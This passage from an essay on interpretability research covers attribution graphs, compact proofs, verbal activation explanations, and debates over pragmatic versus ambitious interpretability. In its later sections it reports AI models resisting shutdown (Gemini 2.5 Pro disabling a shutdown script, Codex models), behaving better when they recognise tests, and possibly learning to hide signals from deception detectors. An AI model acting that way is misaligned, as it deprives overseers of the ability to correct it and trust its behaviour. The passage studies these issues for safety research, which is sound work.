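This formula explains why both earlier teams had evidence for their accounts. The input $x$ affects a neuron only through $b\cdot\rho(x)a$, where $\rho(x)$ is the matrix for $x$. This number depends only on which of the five vectors $x$ sends to $b$, so it takes at most five values over the 120 rearrangements, one for each coset. A team could therefore find cosets by studying how neurons respond to different inputs, or a representation by comparing the weights with matrices. Wu and colleagues say that neither earlier explanation fully accounts for the networks' behaviour, and they describe their own as a step towards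 unifying the two.

The dispute supports the second premise, since two seemingly incompatible accounts had both passed serious tests. It also shows that such a tie can sometimes be broken. The deciding evidence was already in the weights, but nobody had looked for it in the right form.

### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to show that their explanation was better than the earlier ones. Jason Gross, who is also a co-author of Wu's paper, introduced this method with colleagues in 2024, using networks that find the largest of four numbers. The idea is that anyone who understands how a network works should be able to prove something about its accuracy without trying every input.

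To apply the method, researchers turn an explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false. A program that always returns 0 meets this requirement but is useless. A program that runs all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements returns the exact accuracy, but it needs no explanation and takes the longest. In between, the procedure is roughly this:

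1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Calculate how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which this difference is too small to overturn the lead.

In the triangle example, the right answer's idealised logit is 1.5 higher than the next highest. If every real logit is within 0.7 of its idealised value, the right answer still leads by at least 0.1. The idealised logit depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, so the idealised lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs and needs to be calculated only once.

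For five objects, the resulting program ran three times as fast as trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks Wu and colleagues had trained. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

This counts in favour of the new explanation, though less than the figures suggest. Cleverer proofs might have given tighter bounds for the earlier explanations. For the 55 per cent of networks below the 95 per cent mark, either the explanation fits badly or the proof allows for errors that never occur together, and we can't tell which from the bound alone. Even if an explanation gives an excellent bound, a rival might give an equally good one. And if one explanation gives a tighter bound while another gives a shorter proof, someone has to decide which matters more.

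Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs above the other methods they examine, including circuits and sparse autoencoders. Jaburi helped develop the work on groups, so this assessment is not independent. Both concede that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models, where superposition adds noise.

### One explanation in different words

A natural reply to the second premise is that many supposedly rival explanations are the same explanation in different terms, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Sun and Toneva propose counting two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

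The XOR network can be described as OR with AND or as OR with NAND, and both descriptions meet this criterion if we are allowed to choose what firing means for each neuron. The algorithm with two one-sided checks doesn't meet it, because the network with OR and AND neurons cannot implement that algorithm. The criterion therefore rules out some competing explanations but not all of them.

The dispute over groups was only partly about wording. Cosets and matrices turned out to be two aspects of the same vectors, but neither team had described those vectors, and describing them made useful proofs possible.

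Sun and Toneva's test of whether two networks work alike has also had some success with language models. Earlier studies found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit for the indirect object task, and that the Pythia models share a different one. The test's results were consistent with this, as similarity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. However, two Pythia models resembled particular GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva are unsure why.

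The researchers generated variants of each model by altering components outside the circuits identified in earlier studies. If several circuits are faithful, the choice of circuit determines which components they can alter, and perhaps the result. The test therefore can't settle which circuit is right, because it assumes one from the start.

### Simplicity and other virtues

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they prefer those with certain virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect such virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science and argue that the virtues are signs of truth, not just matters of taste. They consider three especially important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness (success with data that nobody had when the explanation was made) and being hard to vary.

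The last comes from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if people cannot easily adjust it to fit whatever they observe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as a local maximum of

$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the data given the explanation and $k(E)$ measures the explanation's complexity. With both in bits, an exception that takes 20 bits to state is worth adding only if it raises the log-probability of the data by more than 20 bits.

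Requiring an explanation to be hard to vary penalises patches and special cases, but it does not guarantee a single best explanation. A hard-to-vary explanation is a local maximum, meaning that it is better than similar explanations, so two quite different explanations could both qualify.

Simplicity has a similar problem, because which explanation is simplest depends on how we measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They report that sparse autoencoders improved when researchers penalised description length instead of the number of active latents. The change gave the researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary size and made the features unique under that measure, though a different measure could give a different set of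 features.

It is also doubtful that simpler explanations of trained networks are more likely to be true. Training rewards low error, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that some networks end up with several imperfect copies of one algorithm. An explanation that mentions only one copy is simpler but false. In the network with three units, the circuit {1} is simpler than the whole but leaves out two thirds of what the network does.

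Fruitfulness is a better guide, because a new test can count against the explanation we prefer. Negative inputs, for example, ruled out {1} in favour of {3}. Unification also helped with group operations, where Chughtai and colleagues used one algorithm to explain both modular addition and the rearrangement of objects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi complain that circuit research does badly on unification, because researchers mostly study circuits one at a time and give no credit to explanations that reuse the same parts for related tasks.

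One can also accept the argument but deny that it matters, because an explanation may not have to be unique to help with prediction or control. Méloux and colleagues also judge explanations by these uses, but they regard non-identifiability as a root cause of false discoveries and of explanations that fail on new data. In the three-unit network, the choice between rival explanations matters for some inputs and not for others. For inputs between 0 and 1, doubling either unit 1 or unit 3 doubles the output. At an input of −1, doubling unit 3 still doubles the output, from −1 to −2, but doubling unit 1 leaves it at −1.

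## What it takes to explain a single output

Researchers often explain one answer by naming one feature, as in "the Texas feature explains why the model answered Austin". Such a sentence can make at least four claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature was active | A record of the activations |
| Changing the feature changes the output | An intervention, compared with normal runs |
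| The feature caused this output on this occasion | The same prompt run again without the feature, and a statement of what else stays fixed |
| The feature is how the model does the task | Interventions on many kinds of prompt, and reasons to reject other mechanisms |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" to match claims with evidence. The lowest rung is association (do A and B occur together?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the highest is the counterfactual (would B have been different on this occasion if A had been different?). Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

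If a probe can predict from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request, the activations contain information about refusal, but the model may not compute refusal there. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, the change affects refusal under the conditions of the test. The same change may fail on a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards), and the model may normally refuse through a different mechanism. For one successful jailbreak, we can also ask which change would have made the model refuse. The answer applies only to that run unless we also know how the relevant causes interact on other prompts.

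In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. They call these gaps potential because they inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims very hard to verify. Neural networks seem to make this easier, because we can run the same prompt again with a single change, whereas a doctor can't withhold a drug from a patient who has already taken it, but we still have to decide what else to hold fixed. In the earlier example of a backup, we can see what the network would have done without part A by removing A and letting part B take over. The output stays at 1, so A seems not to matter. If we instead hold B at its normal value of 0 when we remove A, the output falls to 0, which shows that A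 produced the output on this occasion.

### Steering as evidence

Researchers often support a claim about a feature by steering the model with it, for example by adding the feature's direction to the activations. If adding a "refusal" direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, this shows that the direction can cause refusals, but not that it caused the refusals that happen without steering.

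Suppose a model refuses whenever u + v is greater than 4. On a harmful request, u is 5 and v is 0, so the model refuses. On a harmless request, both are 0, and the model refuses if an experimenter adds 6 to v. Yet v contributed nothing to the refusal of the harmful request, and removing it would not have changed that output.

Joshi and colleagues add that a steering direction may mix several concepts, that other directions may work equally well, and that steering may exploit a shortcut that the model does not normally use. They would be more confident that the model itself uses the direction if the effect carried over to other kinds of text and combined with the rest of the computation as expected. Removing a feature that was active in an ordinary run tests more directly what it did there, though other components can compensate and hide the effect.

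### How attribution graphs work

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a method for tracing a single output back through a model. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their contributions to one another and to the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make one:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. A penalty keeps most features at zero.
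2. Substitute the transcoder for the MLP blocks. This gives the replacement model.
3. For the chosen prompt, add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the original model's.
4. Fix the attention patterns, and the rescaling factors in layer normalisation, at their values from the original run.
5. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
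6. Prune the graph to the parts with the most influence, then group similar features by hand and label the groups.
7. Change some of the features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph.

The replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely token as the original on about half the test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent.

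After steps 3 and 4, the output matches the original exactly. This is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms would force a match however poor the transcoder was. What the two steps provide is simple arithmetic. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The target's total input is the sum of these contributions, and the target is active if the sum exceeds its threshold. For illustration, suppose that a "Texas" feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 3 contributes 6 to a "say Austin" feature, that a "say a capital" feature contributes 2, and that an error term contributes 1. The total is 9, and we can account for 8 of it.

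To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues convert the contributions to each node into shares, ignoring their signs, and multiply the shares along each path. If "Texas" supplies 60 per cent of the input to "say Austin", which supplies half the input to the logit of "Austin", the product for this path is 0.3. A node's influence is the sum of these products over all its paths to the output. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

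The checks in step 7 matter because the replacement model could reach the original model's output in a different way. Across pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. They kept attention patterns fixed in their checks, so they couldn't detect effects that work by changing attention.

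### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same before it produces a word, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

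In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group. Both routes led to a "say Austin" group, which raised the logit of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model took both steps, but that shortcut reasoning took place alongside them. They then tested the graph on the original model:

| Change | Effect |
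|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives completions that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

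They chose the labels and groups before they measured these effects. Some agreement with the graph was automatic because their procedure holds features at chosen values up to a certain layer, which forces direct effects before that layer to match. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

The swap to California is the most impressive result because the features came from a different prompt and changed the answer in a specific way. It is still steering, and by itself it shows only that the model can get from a state to its capital. But the first experiment shows that the "Texas" features normally depend on "Dallas", which makes a good case that the two-step route contributed to the answer.

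It is harder to tell how much the "Texas" features contributed, because Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Suppose "Austin" leads by 5 points and the "Texas" features supply 3 of them. Removing the features would leave a lead of 2, so the model would still answer "Austin". Reversing their activation would change their contribution from 3 to −3, putting "Austin" 1 point behind. The model would then give a different answer, even though it could have answered "Austin" without the features.

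### The five conditions applied

The evidence that the "Texas" features were active and that changing them changes the output is strong, and the evidence that they helped to cause "Austin" is good. As a terminal explanation of the output, though, the account falls well short:

| Condition | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The stopping point is not arbitrary | Failed | The account stops at attention patterns and error terms because the method cannot explain them |
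| It names a real causal kind | Partly met | Features for states play the same role on two prompts, but people grouped them by hand |
| It omits nothing that makes a difference | Failed | The diagram leaves out error terms, attention and many active features |
| The interpreter does not read it in | Partly met | The labels predicted the effects of interventions, but the graph describes a replacement model |
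| No rival fits equally well | Partly met | Memorisation alone does not fit, but different divisions of the work between the two routes might |

A prompt that an induction head could complete shows the problem with attention most clearly. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token, which is the main thing an induction circuit explains. The Dallas graph also takes as given where each head attends.

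Ameisen and colleagues tested whether "say X" groups correspond to single features. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A group such as "say Austin" may therefore be a convenient collection rather than a causal kind, much like the compound features that sparse autoencoders learn. The swaps offer some evidence of a real boundary between US states and other places. Lindsey and colleagues sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly when they replaced Texas with a place that was not a US state, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into the circuit.

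A graph can also omit a cause when that cause is a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress "can't answer" features. An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan must include the fact that the "can't answer" features were inactive, but a standard graph includes only active features. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

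Two-digit addition shows more clearly how interpreters may read the wrong meaning into a feature. On 36 + 59, one set of paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and these combined to give 95. Because there are only 10,000 problems of this type, Ameisen and colleagues could see exactly when each feature was active, and they found mistakes in labels they had based on sample texts. For example, they had labeled a feature for "6 plus 9" as a feature for any sum ending in 5, which would also have been active on 7 plus 8.

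They also found that a neat result from an intervention can be misleading. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected if it had added 6 to 6.

One part of the account of addition doesn't depend on how features are labeled. A feature adds up its inputs before it applies a threshold. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the second two pairs together contain the same four numbers as the first two and so supply the same total input. A network therefore can't detect "sums to 5" in one step from the separate numbers. It needs intermediate features such as "6 plus 9".

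Rival accounts are hard to rule out partly because cross-layer transcoders tend to shorten chains of steps. In graphs for one prompt about capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. On another prompt, a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another disappeared from the cross-layer graph. The shortcut in the Dallas graph could be a similar artefact, in which case the two-step route contributed more to the output than the graph shows.

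### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, though they hesitate to give a number, that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases and say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one case where the method failed, a prompt written in scrambled letters asked for malicious software, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled text were error terms, so they could not trace where the refusal came from.

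Anthropic has since released open-source tools for the method and used them to study multi-step reasoning in two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, presents replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations.

*ADAG* (2026) replaces hand-made groups and labels with automatic ones. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" gave the model a 93 per cent probability of answering "Texas". This fits the two-step account, since the model then names the state instead of its capital. When a group labelled "Dallas Texas" was steered, "Austin" remained the most likely answer at 53 per cent, followed by "Oklahoma" at 22. Many groups concerned other states and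 hardly affected the answer, so automation does not yet produce a graph containing only the parts that matter to the answer.

### Explanations in plain words

Attribution graphs take considerable time and effort to read. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and turns it back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

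$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared distance of activations from their mean}}$$

The autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

The researchers used the method to investigate a puzzling answer from Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbal explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this, with features for numbers ending in 91 already active on the original question. The graph also showed that the model attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's result, which is some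 of the information about attention that the Dallas graph lacked.

On the causal ladder, a verbal explanation alone is evidence about what an activation contains, not about what caused the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable even about the contents, because the verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't encode. Suppose an activation contained "Dallas" and "capital" but nothing about Texas. The verbalizer might infer Texas from "Dallas" and write that the model is thinking of Texas. A reader would then credit the model with an intermediate step that only the verbalizer had taken. Probes and sparse autoencoders are less likely to add information in this way, because they do much simpler calculations.

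The explanations also contain false statements about the text itself. Readers can catch these by checking the text, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that similar errors about the model's reasoning would be harder to detect. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

One way to test an explanation is to edit it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a couplet that the model was going to end with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit and related words throughout the explanation to make it about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, and the model then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". However, the edited text contained those words, so the steering might simply have made them more likely. A second experiment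 avoided this problem. The user had asked for an odd number, but the model had chosen even ones because its instructions indicated a reward for them. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd answers more often. This is better evidence that the explanations captured something that affected the choice, although the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the setup.

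Accurate reconstruction does not show that an explanation is true. Training a natural language autoencoder normally begins with summaries in which Claude guesses what a model might be thinking about. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in which Claude wrote false summaries instead. After training, the autoencoder had a reconstruction score of 0.68, against 0.70 for one trained in the usual way, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible as descriptions of the text. Only 7.6 per cent of the usual version's statements were plausible. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, at 64 per cent for statements about themes and 24 per cent for details, but its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61.

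So very different descriptions can meet the training criterion almost equally well, which is the identifiability problem again. One possible reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. In a side experiment, the researchers kept only the paragraph of each summary about the end of the text, and the autoencoder still scored 0.67.

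## The case for explanations judged by their use

Some philosophers and interpretability researchers think an explanation should give people what they need for a particular question or task, and that a further standard of completeness is unnecessary or not worth the effort. The attribution graph for "Austin" failed two of the five conditions outright, but researchers could use it to swap "Texas" for "California" and make the model answer "Sacramento". They think this success matters more than the failures.

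People call both views "pragmatic", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of the word. A theory of explanation can be pragmatic because it ties explanation to a practical goal, such as prediction or control, or because it makes the interests and situation of the people asking part of what an explanation is. Researchers in the pragmatic movement in interpretability mostly use the word in the first sense, while the best-known philosophical theory is pragmatic in the second.

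### Explanations as answers

An explanation is an answer to a why-question, according to van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of such questions. Each question has three parts:

- a topic, which is the fact to be explained
- a contrast class, which is a set of alternatives that did not happen
- a relevance relation, which determines what sort of answer the person wants, such as a cause or a function

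A good answer is true, makes the topic more probable relative to the alternatives, and does this better than rival answers. Suppose a model outputs "Paris" and "Rome" equally often across many prompts about capitals. Learning that a particular prompt names France might raise the odds to 99 to 1 in favour of "Paris", so the country is a good answer to "why Paris rather than Rome?"

Context supplies the contrast and the relevance relation, and van Fraassen concludes that "being an explanation is essentially relative". If he is right, nobody should look for a final explanation, because an account explains a fact only in a context.

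He supports this with a story about a tower. We normally explain the length of a shadow by the height of the tower that casts it, but in the story someone explains the height by the length of the shadow, because the builder designed the tower to cast a shadow that long. The direction of explanation seems to depend on what the audience wants to know. Critics, including Kitcher and Salmon (1987) in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, reply that the builder's desire for the shadow, not the shadow itself, caused the height. The same reply applies to the claim that an induction head exists because it continues repeated sequences, since its weights come from training and not from anything the head does now.

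Kitcher and Salmon mainly object that van Fraassen puts no limit on the relevance relation. They imagine a relation of "astral influence" between the time of a person's death and the positions of the planets at that moment. If any relation will do, the planets explain the death, and any truth can explain any other. Someone could also define a relation between a model's answer and the number of letters in the prompt. Unrestricted alignment maps have the same defect, which is how researchers matched an algorithm to untrained networks.

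Van Fraassen can answer that current science supplies the limit, since astronomers do not recognise astral influence. This rules out explanations that appeal to the planets, but it makes a scientific explanation little more than an answer that scientists currently approve of. It also does not help when scientists agree on the facts but disagree about whether a theory explains them, as interpretability researchers often do. Kitcher and Salmon also see a dilemma for van Fraassen. If there is no limit, anything explains anything, but if there is one, theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observations, which he does not accept. Cani (2016) defends van Fraassen in *The Pragmatics of explanation* and thinks the objection misunderstands the role of context.

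For neural networks, the second option seems acceptable. A researcher's interests can determine the contrast, but once the question is fixed, interventions can show which answers are wrong, regardless of what the researcher hoped to find. So van Fraassen's theory gives us good reason to think that we choose what to explain, but less reason to think that we also choose the explanation.

### Reasons without the mechanism

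Another argument for incomplete explanations starts from the people who receive them. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, considers someone affected by an automated decision, such as a prisoner whom a program rates as likely to reoffend. Developers often explain such decisions with a simplified model that does not follow the network's actual calculation. Zerilli argues, against critics who regard this as a defect, that an explanation is often good enough to judge whether a decision was justified if it is brief and accurately predicts what the system will do with other inputs.

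His argument begins with how we judge people:

1. When a council bans tall buildings, it gives two or three reasons, and nobody asks for scans of the members' brains.
2. Automated systems now make decisions that people used to make, and the workings of a brain are no easier to follow than those of a neural network.
3. Without a special reason to treat them differently, the same standard should apply to both.

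Zerilli also defends the two properties separately. He argues that brevity lets a person understand the reason, and that successful prediction is evidence that the stated factors were really at work. He does not think prediction is enough on its own, because someone could simulate a system perfectly without understanding it any better.

One of his examples is a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures were in snow. The short explanation "It treats snow as a sign of a wolf" predicts that the network will mistake a husky in snow for a wolf. It also shows that the classification was unjustified, although it leaves out how the network detects snow.

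Some questions need a deeper explanation. Zerilli mentions a system that might link asthma with recovery from pneumonia. The likely reason is that doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. A person who knew only that the system counted asthma in a patient's favour could predict its scores but would not know whether to act on them. Zerilli also accepts that engineers need deeper explanations to prevent malfunctions.

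His defence also assumes that the systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. That was reasonable for the classifiers he discusses but is less safe for recent language models, which can behave differently when they detect a test. Their past behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to their later behaviour.

### The pragmatic vision

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now choose a "North Star", a problem whose solution would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). They then measure progress on a "proxy task", a related problem they can test on current models.

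They were disappointed by how little progress ambitious work, including their own, had made. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and when researchers ablated one component, others compensated for it. Models had also begun to use tools and act over many steps, which made their behaviour harder to trace. But people with only a partial understanding of a model were getting useful results.

The main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic found a direction associated with this recognition and subtracted it from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

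Nanda and colleagues conclude that deep understanding is not necessary for useful work. The audit needed little understanding to produce the 8 per cent figure, but interpreting that figure requires more. They note that the direction might include concepts related to misalignment, in which case the intervention could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt that this happened, but ruling it out would require knowing more about what the direction represents.

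Researchers who take the pragmatic approach can still pursue understanding. One proxy task is a game in which one group trains a hidden goal into a model and other researchers try to discover it. Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention can also serve as one. Nanda and colleagues reject a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error as a measure of progress, because nobody knows how much a given reduction in error matters.

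They also recommend the simplest method that works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes tests in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model could not both finish its mathematics problems and comply with the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This conflict is a good explanation by Zerilli's standard, and finding it required no access to the activations. However, the explanation did not fully carry over to other models. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the same instruction.

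### The ambitious vision

Four days after Nanda's team announced its change of direction, Leo Gao, who had worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives two reasons to pursue it.

The same behaviour can fit several hypotheses, especially if a model might be hiding its aims. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives little information and can be misleading. A proper debugger shows the program's state and can reveal several false assumptions at once.

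His second reason is that future systems will probably differ from current ones. Someone who repairs software by changing settings until it works can't predict when it will fail again. If we know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working, and we have a better chance of noticing when a change in the model will break it.

There is some evidence for this bet. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, reports that the discovery of induction heads in transformers led to better state space models, an alternative architecture that keeps a running summary of the text. Knowledge of a mechanism in one type of network therefore helped people design another. The essay lists other such successes, but it is a defence of the field and does not count the findings that did not lead to anything useful.

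Gao also thinks researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability can measure their progress. For instance, they can replace a feature's activations with values simulated from its written explanation and check whether the model still performs well. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests devised so far, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter. The weaker tests answer the complaint that the work has no feedback, but the zero scores on the strongest tests show that the goal is still far away.

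A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that the goal is attainable. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns the answer, which could require knowing the whole network in detail. If Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable, the commenter sees little reason to call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic. The objection to certainty is fair, but Gao could still want explanations that carry over to new models rather than only score well on current ones.

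Others have worried about judging interpretability research by its performance on tasks. A commenter called Richard pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that once people judge research by whether a safety metric improves, they stop asking separately whether it has taught them how the model works. Studying a model's internals also takes more work than prompting it, so simpler methods may outperform it before researchers have learned much. Yogesh concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

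That choice may be too stark, since the hidden-goal game rewards understanding and produces a score. But the game also shows why Yogesh is worried. The players had access to a dataset that contained some of the suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search of the text. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic may reduce this risk by following their curiosity until they think they know what is going on, and using an objective task mainly as a final check.

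### A detector for deceptive answers

Imagine a detector that reads a language model's activations and flags deceptive answers. It could be a simple probe. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes". Suppose the detector flags all of 1,000 deceptive answers that its designers had not used in training, and none of 1,000 honest ones.

If future deceptive answers resemble a random sample of the same sort, a user can infer quite a lot without knowing how the detector works. A detector that missed a fraction $p$ of them would pass all 1,000 tests with probability

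$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

This falls below 5 per cent once $p$ exceeds about 0.3 per cent, so the user can be fairly confident that the detector misses no more than about 3 in 1,000 such answers. But the calculation does not cover a different kind of deception.

Nanda and colleagues give the obvious way for this to go wrong. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. Another detector might respond when the model represents one answer as correct and gives a different one. If every deceptive answer in the test had both properties, and no honest one had either, the two detectors would get the same score. They would differ elsewhere:

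| New case | Detector of explicit plans to lie | Detector of conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a false answer without stating a plan | Misses it | Flags it |
| The model describes a character's plan to lie, then answers honestly | May raise a false alarm | Raises no alarm |
| The model plans to mislead someone using only true statements | Flags it | Misses it |

An account of what the detector tracks lets the user predict these results before any of the cases arise, rather than hope that new cases resemble the old. The last row shows that the account is useful even when it reveals a limitation of the detector. A user who knows that the detector tracks conflicting answers knows to find some other protection against misleading truths.

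A defender of the pragmatic approach would add all three cases to the benchmark. Nanda and colleagues similarly urge researchers to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from the real goal. But the three cases came from guesses about what the detector tracks, and someone without such guesses would not know which cases to add. Evidence from use and hypotheses about the mechanism therefore depend on each other more than the dispute suggests.

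This example is also a problem for the ambitious side. Nanda and colleagues had expected probes built from sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data because people could interpret their parts, but the probes mostly did not. Evidently, the parts of a detector can have readable labels without anyone having a correct account of what it tracks. If nobody can provide such an account for a large model today, the model's owner has to choose between a detector with a good record and no detector. Using the detector is sensible as long as nobody treats its record as evidence about cases unlike those in the test.

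The account that the detector "responds to explicit plans to lie" is useful but modest. It does not explain how the model forms such plans or establish whether deception is a single causal kind. A relative explanation of the detector could be enough to warn about its main weakness. The case supports Gao's claim that understanding helps with new situations, but it does not show that the understanding has to be complete.

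### Whether wide usefulness amounts to knowing the kind

Suppose a deception detector went on to work in every language, on every topic and in ten new models. Its designers might then seem to have found what deception is in a language model, even if they could not describe it. Causal kinds support reliable predictions about new members, so the detector's success would be some evidence that it had picked out such a kind.

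The strength of the evidence depends on what varies between the cases. A falling barometer predicts storms in many countries and seasons, but it tracks air pressure, so a pressure chamber can make it fall under a clear sky. Someone who knew nothing about pressure could not have learned this from any number of successes in ordinary weather. Likewise, a deception detector might respond to a by-product that accompanies deception in every model anyone has tried.

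Training can make a deception detector unreliable. If developers penalise a model whenever the detector raises an alarm, the model may become honest, or it may keep deceiving people without the by-product that the detector picks up. Another commenter on Gao's essay thinks this limits how far pragmatic methods can go, because using a signal to correct a model encourages the model to hide that signal. He expects a deeper understanding to help developers correct the cause of the deception and perhaps to make hiding harder, though nobody has shown that it would.

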